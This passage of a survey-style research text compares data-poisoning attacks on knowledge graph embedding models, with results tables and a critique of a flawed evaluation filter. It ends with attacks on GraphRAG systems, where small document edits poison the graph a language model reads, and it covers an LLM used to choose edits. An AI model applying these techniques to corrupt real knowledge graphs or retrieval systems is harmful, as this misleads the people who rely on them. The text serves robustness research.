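Betz and colleagues compared this attack with seven white-box attacks: the benefit score and six similarity methods from the attribution study. Each experiment used 100 targets that the model ranked first on both sides, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows MRR, which was 1 before the attacks. The "best white-box" column shows the result of the strongest of the seven attacks in each row.

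| Graph | Model | Edit | Retraining only | Random | Benefit score | Best white-box | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | Deletion | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | Deletion | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | Deletion | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.789 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | Addition | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
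| WN18RR | ComplEx | Addition | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | Addition | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | Deletion | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | Deletion | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | Deletion | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | Addition | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
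| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | Addition | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | Addition | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

The rule-based attack came within 0.01 of the best white-box attack for every deletion, and it beat all seven for additions on WN18RR. For additions on FB15k-237, it fell behind by 0.01 to 0.02. Knowing the vectors, the architecture and the loss function therefore gave the white-box attacker very little advantage here.

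The rules also support the reversed-triple account of WN18RR, since Betz and colleagues found that the symmetric rule in the third example explains many of the targets there. On FB15k-237, they ran several successive deletion attacks on the same target and often found further strong explanations. The graph also records that Sawashiro lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, so her nationality remains easy to predict after the attacker deletes her birthplace.

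### A flaw in the earlier evaluation

Betz and colleagues also found that the attribution study had measured MRR differently before and after each attack. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the standard filter before the attack, but afterwards the filter no longer excluded the deleted triples or any test triple outside the set of targets. If a film has two actors in the test data and only one is a target, the other could then count as a wrong answer and lower the target's rank.

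In one example, this change of filter lowered MRR from 1.0 to 0.756 with no attack and no retraining. With the attack, it fell to 0.619. An attacker could exploit the flaw by deleting a true triple that scored above the target, since that triple would then count against the target's rank.

On FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR fell to about 0.66 after random edits. Retraining explains only part of this fall, since with the full filter in place, retraining alone lowers the MRR only to about 0.87. The filter probably accounts for most of the rest, and it may also help explain why *eXpath* reported smaller falls on the same dataset.

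Correcting the filter also reduces the damage attributable to the attacks. On FB15k-237, no attack on DistMult or ComplEx lowered MRR by more than 0.05 beyond the effect of retraining alone. On WN18RR, the correction makes little difference, and the best deletions still lower the models' MRR by more than 0.7.

### Untargeted attacks

The attacks so far all start from a fact that the attacker wants the model to predict less well. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who knows neither the test triples nor the model and wants to lower performance on the whole test set. Their attack also uses rules, which it learns with NCRL, a neural rule learner.

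For deletions, the attacker takes the 50 rules with the highest confidence for each relation and finds the recorded facts that these rules predict correctly. The attacker scores each fact by combining the confidences of the rules that predict it, then deletes the facts with the highest scores. These facts are the rules' conclusions, whereas Betz and colleagues delete the evidence. Without them, a model has fewer examples from which it could learn the rules.

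For additions, the attacker takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the conditions with another that often occurs around the same entities. For example, a false rule might be that people were born in the country where they studied. The attacker then adds some of the false facts that the altered rules predict.

The budget is far larger than in the targeted attacks. In the main experiments, the attacker adds or deletes as many triples as make up 10% of the training data, about 8,700 for WN18RR and 27,200 for FB15k-237. The table gives the MRR on all test triples. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector from its neighbours.

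| Graph | Model | No attack | Random deletions | Rule-based deletions | Random additions | Rule-based additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.333 |
| WN18RR | R-GCN | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| WN18RR | CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
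| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.276 | 0.259 |
| FB15k-237 | R-GCN | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
| FB15k-237 | CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |

The clearest success is against DistMult on WN18RR, where rule-based additions lowered MRR by 38% and random additions did no harm. The share of correct answers in the top ten fell much less, from 53% to 48%, so many correct answers dropped in rank but stayed in the top ten. On FB15k-237, rule-based deletions gained at most 0.004 over random deletions and did worse than random against both graph neural networks. On both graphs, random additions also lowered these networks' top-ten share more than rule-based additions did.

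Zhao and colleagues also adapted the cosine and gradient attacks from the attribution study, using TransE's vectors and random training triples as stand-in targets. On WN18RR, deleting the triples these attacks chose harmed TransE, DistMult and ComplEx less than deleting random triples. The attacks were designed to find the support for one fact, and they gave no advantage here because the attacker did not know which facts mattered.

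### Later work on poisoning KGE models

*LLMAtKGE* presents the choice of edit as a multiple-choice question to a language model with 8 billion parameters. For a deletion, a filter narrows the neighbouring triples to between 3 and 30, and the language model picks one and explains its choice. For an addition, the language model picks an entity to insert into an existing fact, from entities that are central in the graph and two or three steps from the target. The attacker needs the graph and its text descriptions but no access to the KGE model.

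On WN18RR, the deletions lowered MRR to 0.21 for DistMult and ComplEx and to 0.14 for ConvE, whereas the attack by Betz and colleagues lowered it to 0.29, 0.31 and 0.22 respectively. But the prompt includes a worked example whose explanation recommends deleting the reversed triple, which is the best tactic on much of WN18RR. With additions against DistMult, *LLMAtKGE* lowered MRR only to 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the rule-based attack. On FB15k-237, its random deletions left DistMult with an MRR of 0.66, as in the attribution study and far below the 0.87 that Betz and colleagues measured with the corrected filter. *LLMAtKGE* may therefore have used the flawed filter.

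Other recent work measures robustness without choosing edits. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, tested five models on five graphs by corrupting a random share of the training examples in three ways: replacing the subject or relation, inverting the labels, or adding noise to the vectors. Inverting labels did the most damage and adding noise did moderate damage. Replacing subjects or relations did little damage, and even improved some models that had performed poorly.

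These three kinds of corruption are hard to compare. Inverting the labels of a single pair, such as (Einstein, born in), marks every answer except Ulm as correct. On FB15k-237 that changes about 14,500 labels at once, so it unsurprisingly does more harm than replacing one entity. A poisoning attacker cannot add noise to the vectors. According to *LLMAtKGE*, the same three kinds of corruption appear in a later paper by the group, *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

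None of these newer methods decodes a latent vector. Zhao and colleagues derive edits from rules, *LLMAtKGE* selects from a list, and Kapoor and colleagues make random replacements.

### What the attacker gains and gives up

An attack that starts from facts in the graph always produces a complete triple of existing entities and relations, so it cannot join the subject of one pair to the relation of another, as the inverter network can. The triple may still be absurd. If the target is (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and the decoy city is Lima, the symmetry attack adds (Lima, born in, Marie Curie). Betz and colleagues deliberately choose senseless additions. A type check could reject many of these triples and many of CRIAGE's. It cannot detect deletions, because they add no false facts to the graph.

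Most of these attackers also need less access. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the learned vectors to choose relations and decoys, but Betz and colleagues need only the graph and the target, and Zhao and colleagues need only the graph. An outsider who can edit a public graph could realistically have that much access.

The attacker gives up any direct estimate of how the edit will change the target's score. A rule's confidence measures how often the rule is right in the graph, which may differ from how much the model relies on it. A confident rule may point to a fact that the model doesn't need for its prediction, as with Sawashiro's birthplace. The composition attack on TransE shows that an edit can even help the target. An attacker who knows the vectors could use rules to make a shortlist and then apply the influence formula to each triple on it, but Betz and colleagues did not test this combination.

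These attacks also depend on the patterns in the graph. Inversion needs inverse relations, and the rule-based attack has nothing to delete if no rule predicts the target. The benefit score and CRIAGE can rank candidate triples even when no simple pattern connects them to the target.

### Graphs that language models read as text

In GraphRAG, a newer approach, a language model answers questions using facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. A false fact can reach the language model as text, without passing through a KGE model or waiting for retraining, so the attacker has no vector to decode. *RAG Safety* argues that the earlier results on KGE models make the poisoning of GraphRAG systems an urgent question. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) attacks the documents from which a system builds its graph. Its targeted attack changed 48 of 94,496 words and succeeded on 93.1% of the chosen questions.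 A second attack changed 60 of 134,072 words, including pronouns and other references that help the system recognise when two passages mention the same entity, and reduced accuracy on questions from 95% to 50%. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) uses poisoning as a defence, where the owner of a private graph adulterates it so that a stolen copy is useless.
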